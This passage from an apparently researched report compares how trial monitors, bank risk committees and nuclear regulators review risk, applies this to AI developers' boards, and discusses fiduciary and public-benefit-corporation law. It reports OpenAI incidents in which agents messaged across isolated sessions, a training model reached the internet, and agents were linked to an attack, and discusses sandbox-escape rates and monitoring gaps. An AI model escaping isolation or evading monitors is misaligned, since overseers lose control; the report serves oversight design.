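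The best-known evidence for such arrangements comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), in which Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large, listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored each company's risk management with an index based partly on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the directors on the risk committee had banking experience, and how often the committee met. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in the company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days).

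Companies with a higher score before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. Cautious banks might choose stronger risk managers, so caution could explain both the higher scores and the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences in culture but not of changes that affect both the score and the risk. The index also combines the committee with the risk officer's status, so the study cannot show that a committee alone would have helped.

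Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) give more reason for doubt on that point in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, which found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that such committees can still be useful, because their job may be to ensure that the bank takes the amount of risk its board has chosen. That is a fair defence from a shareholder's point of view, but depositors, or people exposed to a dangerous AI model, would want to know who chose that amount.

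Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, according to its parent company's proxy statement. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year. It failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew or tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023 under its vice chair Michael Barr, found that managers had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks. When the bank's models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the assumptions to make the exposure look smaller. The review also blamed the Federal Reserve's supervisors, who had identified serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

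A rule requiring quarterly meetings would not have prevented any of this. The committee met far more often than that about a risk any bank can calculate, and still did not stop it.

### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

A nuclear plant may run for 60 years, during which its steel ages, its staff retire and scientists learn more about earthquakes and floods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (2013), in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends that the operator re-examine the whole plant about every ten years. The review covers 14 subjects, including the condition of equipment, emergency planning and how the organisation is run. European Union law has required reviews at least this often since 2014.

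The operator has to compare the plant with current standards as well as those it met when it opened. Suppose engineers built a sea wall in 1985 to withstand the highest flood they thought likely, and newer research suggests that the sea could rise a metre higher. The review should identify this gap even if the wall has not failed and nobody has broken a rule. The operator then proposes improvements, and the national regulator decides whether they are enough for the plant to keep running. The regulator's separate assessment matters because the operator has an interest in finding few expensive problems.

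The United States has not adopted the ten-yearly review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a plant for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time. The renewal review focuses on how the operator will manage ageing parts. For everything else, the NRC has relied on continuous oversight: inspectors based at the plant, published ratings updated every quarter, and new requirements when it learns of a danger. To impose a requirement that is not necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must generally show that the safety benefit is substantial and justifies the cost. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, so the details of this system are changing.

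Continuous oversight finds many problems sooner than a review every ten years would. But inspectors who check hundreds of separate issues may never ask whether the whole plant would meet today's standards. Regulators can also yield to pressure from operators. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by 31 December so that inspectors could look for cracks. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown.

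### The four fields compared

The table gives nuclear plants two rows because the international and American approaches differ so much.

| Review | Interval | What triggers an extra review | Who reviews | Power to stop | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring committee | Set in the charter, often every 6 to 12 months | New safety concerns or results from another trial | Outside experts whom the sponsor appoints | Recommends; the sponsor decides | Secret during the trial; researchers usually publish the results afterwards |
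| Research ethics board | At least yearly, except for much low-risk research | An unexpected problem or a proposed change | Scientists and lay members, at least one from outside | Can suspend or end a study | Mostly private |
| Bank risk committee | At least quarterly | A warning from the chief risk officer | Directors, with an independent chair | Depends on what the board delegates | Minutes are private; listed banks disclose members and number of meetings |
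| Nuclear review, international model | About every ten years | A serious incident or major new knowledge | The operator, then the national regulator | The regulator can require changes or closure | Varies by country |
| Nuclear oversight, United States | Continuous, with quarterly ratings | Poor ratings or a serious incident | NRC inspectors | The NRC can order a shutdown | Most ratings and inspection reports are public |

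Most reviewers who can stop an activity on their own authority are outside the organisation that profits from it. A trial's monitoring committee lacks that formal power, but it has great influence because only it has seen the results, and the sponsor would struggle to explain to patients why it had ignored the committee.

### What depends on agreed measurements

AI developers could not use the O'Brien-Fleming limits unchanged. The hormone trial's committee could count breast cancers because doctors agree on what one is, and it could compare the count with that of a similar group of women who took a placebo. An AI developer has no such comparison group, so it cannot see how many attacks criminals would have carried out without the model. It also could not wait for the worst outcomes to accumulate, because even one would be too many.

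Tests cannot easily fill the gap. If a developer runs a model 10,000 times in a sandbox and it never tries to break out, the true rate of attempts could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a million uses by employees would lead to about 300 attempts. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Researchers have far better grounds for making that assumption about a drug's effect on the body.

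Limits of this kind could work for smaller and more frequent failures. A developer could give an old model and a new one the same tasks, count how often each used a password without permission, and decide in advance how large a difference would halt the new model's wider use. The developer would have to define a violation before seeing the results, so that managers could not change the definition to improve the count.

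Bank and nuclear reviewers also rely on measurements, such as the loss a bank would suffer if interest rates rose by two percentage points, or the thickness of a steel wall. The figures can be wrong, and managers can manipulate them, but an outsider with the same data can repeat the calculation. By contrast, two experts who test an AI model for dangerous abilities may reach different answers only because one of them is better at prompting it.

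Developers could adopt much of the rest without an agreed unit for measuring danger. A developer could have an independent analyst prepare the evidence for its directors, let them discuss it without management present, and give its head of safety direct access to the board. It could also require less proof to stop than to continue. It could just as easily copy the hormone trial's rehearsal by showing the directors several hypothetical results before a test begins and asking each of them in writing which ones would make them refuse a release.

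## How often a board should review, and what should trigger a review between dates

A clinical trial's monitoring committee may meet every six months, a bank's risk committee every three months, and a nuclear operator may re-examine its plant every ten years. These intervals roughly match how fast the risks change, since patients' results accumulate over months and a plant's steel ages over decades. AI models can change within weeks, so an AI developer's directors can't simply copy an interval from another field.

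Boards also have to decide how far to rely on fixed dates. Scheduled reviews catch gradual changes and should be hard to skip unnoticed, while triggered reviews catch sudden changes but depend on someone reporting them. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a mixture. People disagree about how much a board can safely leave to triggers between meetings, which depends partly on how much can happen in that time.

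### How much a model can change between reviews

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tracks the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 197 days over the full study period, and about every 131 days since 2023.

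If the length of task a model can manage doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A developer whose best model could manage a one-hour task at one yearly review would have a model that could manage an eight-hour task by the next. The length grows by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly reviews and about 1.2 between monthly ones. The table also shows a slower rate, close to METR's figure for the whole period, and a faster one.

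| Time between reviews | Growth if length doubles every 6.5 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.6 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Six months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Three months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR thought most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is right and applies to task length too, a review interval that suits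 this year's models may be too long for next year's.

There are good reasons not to take these numbers too literally. In January METR had few tasks left that the latest models failed, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, where the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Also, a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

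But even the slowest rate in the table means growth of 3.6 times in a year, so a yearly review seems too infrequent for decisions about particular models. The choice between quarterly and monthly reviews is less clear, and depends on whether the faster estimates are correct.

A board could also tie its reviews to progress, for example by requiring one whenever tests showed that task length had grown by half since the last review. That would mean a review about every ten weeks if task length doubled every four months, and about every five weeks if it doubled every two. Reviews would automatically become more frequent as progress sped up, but the trigger would fail if testers could no longer measure the growth, so the board would still need to set a latest permitted date for each review.

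### Sixty-nine days in 2026

OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on 12 May 2026, and the company linked them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, 69 days later. If a board meets every 91 days and the messages begin at a random point in its cycle, the chance that its next meeting is more than 69 days away is 22 in 91, or about 24%. For a board that meets once a year, the chance is about 81%. A board that meets every month would meet at least twice in the 69 days.

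The 24% figure understates the chance that a quarterly board would have met too late, because a meeting after the attack began on 11 July could not have prevented it. Only the 60 days before the attack were useful, and a quarterly board has about a 34% chance of having no meeting in them. The clearest warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation. A quarterly board has about a 15% chance of meeting in any given two weeks, compared with about 47% for a board that meets every 30 days.

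A meeting would also have helped only if a warning had reached it, and OpenAI has not said whether any reached the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). To take an invented figure, suppose there was a one-in-four chance that staff would mention the messages in the directors' papers. A board that met quarterly would then have had about a 16% chance of hearing about them before the attack, and a board that met monthly would have had a 25% chance. If staff had instead reported such things three times out of four, the quarterly board's chance would have been 49%. When bad news seldom reaches directors, better reporting can therefore help them more than extra meetings.

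Since the attack, OpenAI has built much faster triggers for its engineers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

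In the September incident, a model in training reached the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that staff began checking the alert within minutes but stopped the work only after two and a half hours, which seems longer than the August rule allowed. The SSC should ask whether staff thought the alert was false or hesitated to stop an expensive training run. The work stayed paused until 1 October. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

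Part-time directors can't work at that speed and don't need to. Software and engineers can stop the work, and the board's committee can then decide whether it is safe to restart. On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on July 5, and staff resumed the evaluations on July 7. If OpenAI had required the SSC's consent to restart any evaluation linked to a security incident, the directors would have had to consider the matter before the attack. They might still have made the wrong decision, but they could have asked why the server had crashed.

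### The yearly review in the Preparedness Framework

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year. The current version is dated 15 April 2025, so the next review was due by mid-April 2026. The same version was still in force in September 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that this version did not mention OpenAI's new corporate structure or the SSC's power to require safeguards and stop a release.

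OpenAI promised only to review the framework, so staff could have reread it in April 2026 and left it unchanged. But OpenAI does not appear to have announced a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it happened. This weakens the usual argument for fixed dates, because managers can quietly skip a review if they do not have to publish its result.

The framework also contained a trigger. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of danger, for which it had not yet specified safeguards. Until it specified them, the framework required the company to halt further development of such a model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might be at that level for hacking. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which explains that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems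 without a person guiding each step.

The trigger worked only in part. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, but it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released the model in September without publishing a new version of the framework. It had acknowledged the problem in August by announcing that it was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that at the end of September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI didn't announce a new version in the safety policy it published on 18 November, and none appears to have come out by early December.

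OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, has a better schedule. It requires an assessment of the framework itself at least every 12 months. Every six months, OpenAI must also decide whether to update its safety report on each of its most capable models. The framework's most useful rule requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

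The six-monthly check has exceptions, however. OpenAI does not have to update a report if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so a company that releases models in quick succession could leave an old report unchanged while customers still use the old model. The document also applies mostly to released models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the check might not have covered it.

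Neither document provides for taking an urgent problem straight to the board. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track for dangers that develop quickly, but it leads to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The chief executive or his delegate appoints the SAG's members. The SSC "can review decisions", and the board can reverse them, but neither is required to do so on a set date or after a particular event.

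### What a usable review contains

Directors can't re-examine a decision that they have forgotten or never knew about. They therefore need a register of every safety-relevant decision still in force, including permissions for internal use. OpenAI already promises to keep a record of the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. A register would go further by showing what each decision depends on and when it ends. An entry for an imaginary model might look like this:

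| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | On 10 January, the chief technology officer allows 50 employees to write code with an unreleased model |
| Reasons | The model finds faults that the previous one missed, and it never tried to leave its sandbox in tests |
| Assumptions | A person approves every change to the code; monitors run on every session; the model has no access to the internet |
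| Expiry | 31 March, unless the board's committee renews the permission |
| Triggers | An assumption fails; more than 60 people or any automated agents use the model; sessions that should be separate exchange messages |
| Dissent | The head of security objected that the model could read stored passwords |

Reviewers can check the assumptions. For example, they can establish whether monitors ran on every session, even though experts may disagree about whether the model is safe. A director at OpenAI who had asked about this could have found the gap in the company's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

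The expiry date works like the one on a fund adviser's contract. Decisions whose assumptions are likely to fail sooner should expire sooner. Permission to use a new model inside the company might last a month or a quarter, while the safety framework could last a year, provided that certain events trigger an earlier review.

Triggers should describe events that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are. The Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment after a "significant change" in how people can use a model, and the Frontier Governance Framework mentions cases where OpenAI has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Staff who are eager to continue can decide a change was not significant. If any exchange between isolated agents had been a trigger at OpenAI, the team that saw the messages in May 2026 would not have needed to understand them before reporting them.

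Each trigger also needs to specify who must be told and by when, such as the committee's chair within 24 hours. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident, and the SAG settles any disagreement. OpenAI could give employees a similar right to bring an incident to the SSC, which would help when their managers did not want to report it.

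A written dissent helps directors know what to ask about. At OpenAI the chair of the SAG makes any final decision for the group, so the chief executive may receive a recommendation that looks united when the group is divided. A director who knew that two members thought the hacking tests were too weak could ask about those tests. But shareholders or prosecutors may later obtain these records, so lawyers may advise employees to write as little as possible. A board can reduce this problem by asking each dissenter to state briefly what evidence would change their mind, which is useful to directors and harder to make vague.

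### Authority, money and consequences

A good register helps only if directors can afford to act on it. Rohan Sharma, a technical expert on an international committee for AI standards, proposes three tests of whether a developer would keep its safety commitments if it missed a revenue target (*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, 2026).

His first test is authority. The board should state in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their name and reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. The Preparedness Framework clearly names the chief executive or his delegate as the decision-maker, but it lets him decide without waiting for the SAG and does not require him to give the board his reasons before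 a release. The SSC's approval right may fill this gap, but OpenAI has not published the terms of that right.

The second test is financial. Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should calculate how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, obligations to customers, forecasts and employee pay. Sharma offers 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every pause. Anthropic probably has enough cash to pass. It held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year come to about $17 billion over 90 days if they fall evenly. But a company with enough cash may still give its managers bonuses that depend on an early launch, so the calculation has to include pay.

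Sharma's third test is what happens when managers bypass a safeguard. He wants them to report it promptly to the responsible board committee, draw up a plan to correct it and face clear consequences if nobody authorised the override. OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for confirmed breaches of its framework but doesn't specify the consequences. A manager who skipped a test and released a model that happened to cause no harm could reasonably expect to keep her bonus. A board can change that expectation by setting the penalty in advance.

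### Routine approvals, delayed fixes and shared blame

Frequent review can become routine or crowd out more thorough tests, which is why Anthropic lengthened the interval between its assessments in 2024. Directors have even less time than testers. If a developer has 40 permissions that each lapse every quarter, its committee must consider 160 renewals a year. At 20 minutes each, the renewals take more than four hours a month, and tired directors will start to approve them in batches.

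The committee can avoid most of this by reviewing the ten most dangerous permissions every quarter and the other 30 once a year. That makes 70 renewals a year, or about two hours of work a month. Managers would then have a reason to describe a risky permission as minor, so the committee should decide which group each permission belongs to and examine a few of the minor ones at random. Directors may still not pay attention, but they are more likely to notice a problem in ten entries than in 40.

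Engineers should not have to wait for a board meeting to fix a dangerous fault. A developer can let staff tighten a safeguard or stop a model at once and tell the committee afterwards, and require prior approval only to loosen a safeguard or resume the work.

Even an urgent repair can do damage, however. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the crashed server in July, they also wiped the agents' message board and with it some of the evidence of what the agents had been doing. The practices OpenAI proposed in September would help, because they include storing records of agents' activity in a form nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express. A pause can also hold up safety research that uses the same models. After the attack, OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, Help Net Security reported.

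The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. If the research lead, the SAG, the chief executive and the SSC all approve a release, each may rely on the others, and all can share the blame if it goes wrong. Managers may welcome a board review because they can later point to the directors' approval. Each entry in the register should therefore name one executive who made the decision and remains responsible for it after the committee renews it. The minutes should also record how each director voted and which assumptions that director checked. Having to sign a statement that the monitors were running gives a director a reason to check.

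## How a duty to the public differs from a duty to a defined group

A director who votes to renew a permission must judge it on someone's behalf. A pension trustee can list the people she works for, and any of them can complain if she neglects them. An AI developer's directors may owe their loyalty to shareholders, a mission or a balance of several interests, and the people most at risk from a bad decision may never have heard of the company. English judges faced a similar problem more than two centuries ago, when a woman left a fortune to be used for doing good in general.

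### Why a private trust needs beneficiaries

Ann Cracherode, who died in 1802, left about £30,000 (perhaps £2 million today) for the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her cousins challenged the will in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. In 1804, Sir William Grant held that this purpose was too broad to count as charity, and that a non-charitable trust needs "somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". The trust failed, and the money went to her next of kin.

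Lord Eldon upheld the decision a year later. A court must be able to review a trustee's work, correct it, and take over if he dies. Almost anything can count as liberality, so if the bishop had spent everything on marble statues, a judge could not have told whether he had broken his duty.

When a duty is owed to named beneficiaries, a court can check how the fiduciary treated them, starting with whether she was loyal. *Fiduciary Governance* (Miller and Gold, 2015) describes two rules against conflicts. A fiduciary must not let her own interests compete with her duty, and must not take on a competing duty to someone else. Many scholars add that she must actively do what she believes is best for the beneficiary. A trustee who sells the family house cheaply to her brother breaks the first rule. A trustee who lets the roof rot may have no conflict, but she is not doing her best for the family.

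Beneficiaries can also demand information. A decision noted in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Duty to inform and report* entitles them to any material facts they need to protect their interests.

Beneficiaries who have those facts can agree to a risk. For example, putting half the fund into the family restaurant would normally be imprudent. But under the West Virginia Code's *Beneficiary's consent, release or ratification*, a beneficiary who agrees to it cannot later hold the trustee liable, unless the trustee obtained the consent improperly or the beneficiary did not know the material facts or her own rights. English law goes further and, since *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), has let adult beneficiaries who all agree end the trust and take the property.

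Finally, a trustee can compare beneficiaries. Suppose a widow receives the income from £1 million for life and her children then inherit the capital. Bonds that pay 5% would give her £50,000 a year, but the capital would not grow. Shares that pay 2% and grow by 4% a year would give her only £20,000 at first, but would leave the children about £2.2 million after 20 years. The trustee must be fair to both the widow and the children, and can look for a mixture that gives the widow enough to live on. The trustee can do this because she knows how many beneficiaries there are, what each needs and roughly how long each will wait.

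A defined group can be large, and its membership can change. In *Re Denley's Trust Deed*, an English court upheld a trust that kept a sports ground for a company's employees. The trust was for a purpose, but the employees had a direct and tangible interest in it, so they could go to court if the trustees broke its terms. A developer's customers could enforce a duty to keep a model safe for them in much the same way. If the duty were to keep it safe for everyone, nobody could enforce it this way, because no one's interest would stand out from anyone else's.

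### Charities and purpose trusts

A charitable trust is the main exception to the rule in *Morice*. It doesn't need named beneficiaries, only a purpose that the law recognises as charitable, such as education. People benefit from the trust, but none of them has a personal right to its help. If a trust teaches adults to read and turns one man away because the class is full, he can't claim a place as a widow can claim her income. Miller and Gold point out that a charitable trust fails if a court finds that its founder really meant to benefit particular people.

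The trustee must therefore be loyal to the purpose. She still has to avoid conflicts of interest, but she cannot ask the beneficiaries to approve a risk, since no group of them can speak for the rest. She accounts mainly to a public official, usually the state's attorney general. A trustee can be fair to two children by treating them equally, but Miller and Gold think it would be odd to speak of treating two purposes equally. They suggest that a trustee with several purposes should balance them honestly and not knowingly sacrifice one by ignoring it.

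A concrete purpose can still be easy to check. Miller and Gold borrow the example of a nineteenth-century trust to care for old horses that had pulled fire wagons and streetcars. An inspector could have checked the trustees' work by counting the horses and examining their teeth. By the twentieth century no such horses were left. In that situation a court can substitute a similar purpose, but the trustees cannot reinterpret the purpose themselves.

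A trust can fail when its purpose is both broad and not charitable. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, trustees held a fund for purposes that included maintaining "good relations between nations" and preserving the independence of newspapers. These aims were admirable but about as hard to measure as the benefit of humanity. The court held the trust void, partly because nobody could enforce it, according to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*.

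Delaware has largely removed this obstacle by statute. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes a trust valid for any declared purpose that is not impossible to achieve, even if it has no identifiable beneficiary. Delaware amended the section in 2025, according to Northern Trust. Under the later text, published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, receiving money from such a trust does not by itself make a person a beneficiary, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026), nobody can alter or eliminate the trust's purpose except by the procedures the code allows.

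Delaware therefore lets a founder create the kind of trust that the English judges refused to enforce. That makes the trust valid, but does little to help a court decide whether the trustees are doing their job, which was Lord Eldon's worry.

Anthropic gave its purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of those it affects. A trustee who wanted to replace a director for approving a profitable release would therefore have to take the profit into account, whereas the mission-only rule requires members of OpenAI's safety committee to disregard it.

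### A duty to balance, but not a duty to the public

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit, but it sets no weights for the three. These provisions also give directors no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or any interest that the company's conduct affects.

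Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The developer's conduct affected the patients, so its directors should have taken them into account. But the directors did not owe the patients a fiduciary duty to do so.

The balancing rule frees directors from having to put price first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk unfit to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), the directors could have considered what Musk would do with it.

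A Delaware court reached that question for the first time on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its loans. Two of its lenders offered $20 million if they could convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares. The deal would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. They would pay $2.25 a share, although investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock asked for a shareholder vote. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers and approved the deal without a vote.

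An ordinary board that sells control must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, held that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because it would conflict with the balancing rule. Vice Chancellor Cook left open whether courts should review a sale of control at a PBC more strictly than an everyday decision. He dismissed the suit because of a safe harbour in the statute, which treats directors as having fulfilled their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision meets these conditions:

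- The directors were disinterested. MPower's shareholders conceded this.
- They were informed. Cook reasoned that even under the stricter standard, a shareholder would have to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests. MPower's shareholders complained only about the search for a better deal, which concerned their own money.
- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook compared this with the test for waste, under which a company would have to receive practically nothing in return for what it gave.

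These conditions leave directors a great deal of discretion. The shareholders argued late in the case that the committee had not balanced anything, but they had not put this in their complaint or used their right to inspect the company's records. A better-prepared suit could go further. But under the code, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of making directors pay damages, unless a director has a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Owning shares in a PBC does not by itself create a conflict, except where it would at an ordinary company. A founder with billions of dollars in stock can therefore count as disinterested when voting on a release.

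A developer can choose stricter terms by making failure to balance a breach of loyalty in its certificate, even when no director has a conflict. The case also gives boards a practical reason to keep better minutes of safety decisions. Directors who had studied a sales forecast but nothing about the people a model might harm would struggle to show that they had informed themselves about every interest they had to balance.

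The code provides for a kind of scheduled review. At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. For example, a developer could set a limit on how often its models helped with cyberattacks in tests, publish the results and admit that it had exceeded the limit.

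The company could also choose an easier standard, such as the number of safety papers its staff had written. The code does not require it to publish its statements or have them checked by an outsider, though a company can promise both in its certificate or bylaws, along with more frequent statements. Two years between statements is a long time in an industry where even a yearly review of a model may come too late.

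### Loyalty to persons and loyalty to purposes

Miller and Gold explain these arrangements by dividing fiduciaries into two kinds. Some serve a person, as a lawyer serves a client, and would have no task without that person. Others govern for a purpose, and can do so even as the people who benefit change. Duties of the second kind are not owed to any particular person, so someone with a supervisory role, such as an attorney general or a fellow trustee, enforces them.

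Miller and Gold's account fits a safety committee well. The committee can act without listing eight billion beneficiaries, and its duty doesn't depend on any member of the public having a personal claim. But Miller and Gold also say that the purpose must be "tolerably clear". A duty to keep agents away from the open internet meets that condition more easily than a duty to benefit humanity, which requires the board to decide first what counts as a benefit.

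Other scholars keep the idea of a duty to people and extend it to public power. Ethan Leib, David Ponet and Michael Serota argue that judges are fiduciaries of the people. As Miller and Gold summarise the argument, others have entrusted judges with wide discretion, and citizens are vulnerable to how judges use it. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent apply similar reasoning to the state. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), they argue that a state holds its powers in trust for its own people and, together with other states, for humanity. A fiduciary with so many beneficiaries cannot favour them all, so her duty becomes to treat each fairly and reasonably.

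Miller and Gold find the judges' version appealing but vague. "The people" might mean the residents of a court's district, all citizens, foreigners whom a case affects, or future generations. A judge must also be impartial between the two sides, which is hard to reconcile with loyalty to either.

An AI developer resembles a public fiduciary in some respects, because its directors have wide discretion and strangers are vulnerable to how they use it. But citizens entrust a government with its powers and can vote it out, whereas nobody asked a developer to act for humanity, and most people cannot dismiss its directors. The comparison is therefore a good reason for directors to consider the public, but a weaker reason to trust them to decide on the public's behalf. It supports involving bodies that the public did authorise, such as regulators and attorneys general.

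### Divided loyalties and managers who answer to nobody

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), a response to Yale law professor Jack Balkin's proposal that companies such as Facebook should owe fiduciary duties to their users. Directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen argued that the two duties would conflict whenever the company made money from something that was bad for users. If addictive features increase advertising revenue, for example, a director cannot be wholly loyal to both groups.

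Balkin replied that company law already settles such a conflict. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so if the law requires loyalty to users, that duty comes before profit. This is a good answer where the law ranks the two duties, but it doesn't help a PBC much, because the statute requires directors to balance interests without ranking them. OpenAI's mission-only rule does rank them for safety decisions, so it is clearer on this point than the ordinary PBC rule.

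In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued that company leaders have little incentive to protect outsiders at shareholders' expense, since shareholders elect the directors and executives' pay often depends on the share price. They also argued that a duty to consider everyone gives leaders discretion that makes them less accountable to shareholders. A chief executive can cite the company's social purpose to defend poor results, then cite investors' interests to defend layoffs. Bebchuk and Tallarita also feared that promises of responsible management would delay laws that might protect the public better.

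The MPower case lends this argument modest support. Its shareholders faced a cut in their combined stake from 74.5% to 15% and lost in court, partly because the directors had other interests to consider. No student took part in the case, and it did not establish whether the deal was good for students. The support is modest because the shareholders had conceded a great deal and, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the court suggested that the committee's process would have survived stricter review.

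Directors who owe a duty to the public can answer to a specific person or body instead. A charity's trustees answer to an attorney general, and Anthropic's directors answer partly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). How well this works depends on the supervisor's powers. Boston 25 News reports that the trust directly elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. It also nominates a seventh, who might hold the deciding vote, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are likely to control the committee. On that account, the trust's trustees could not be sure of replacing a majority that had ignored the public.

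Another reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection is that directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion, because courts defer to their business judgement, and a vague duty to the public only adds to it. This is true, but shareholders can at least look at the share price. The objection is strongest where nobody has an equivalent measure for the public, as in AI safety.

### One release under four duties

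An imaginary developer has finished a medical model. Hospitals that treat 10 million patients are waiting for it. Each month, it would save 200 of those patients and earn the developer $100 million in profit. Testers estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance that criminals will use it to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people around the world. Three more months of work on safeguards would cut that chance by three quarters. The board must decide whether to release the model now or wait.

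Under a duty to shareholders, directors ask which lawful choice makes the company more valuable in the long run. Waiting costs $300 million. If the company is worth $500 billion and a pandemic would destroy it, a 1 in 100,000 chance of that is an average loss of $5 million. Waiting would save three quarters of this, or $3.75 million. On these figures, releasing now is far better for shareholders, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth, however many people die.

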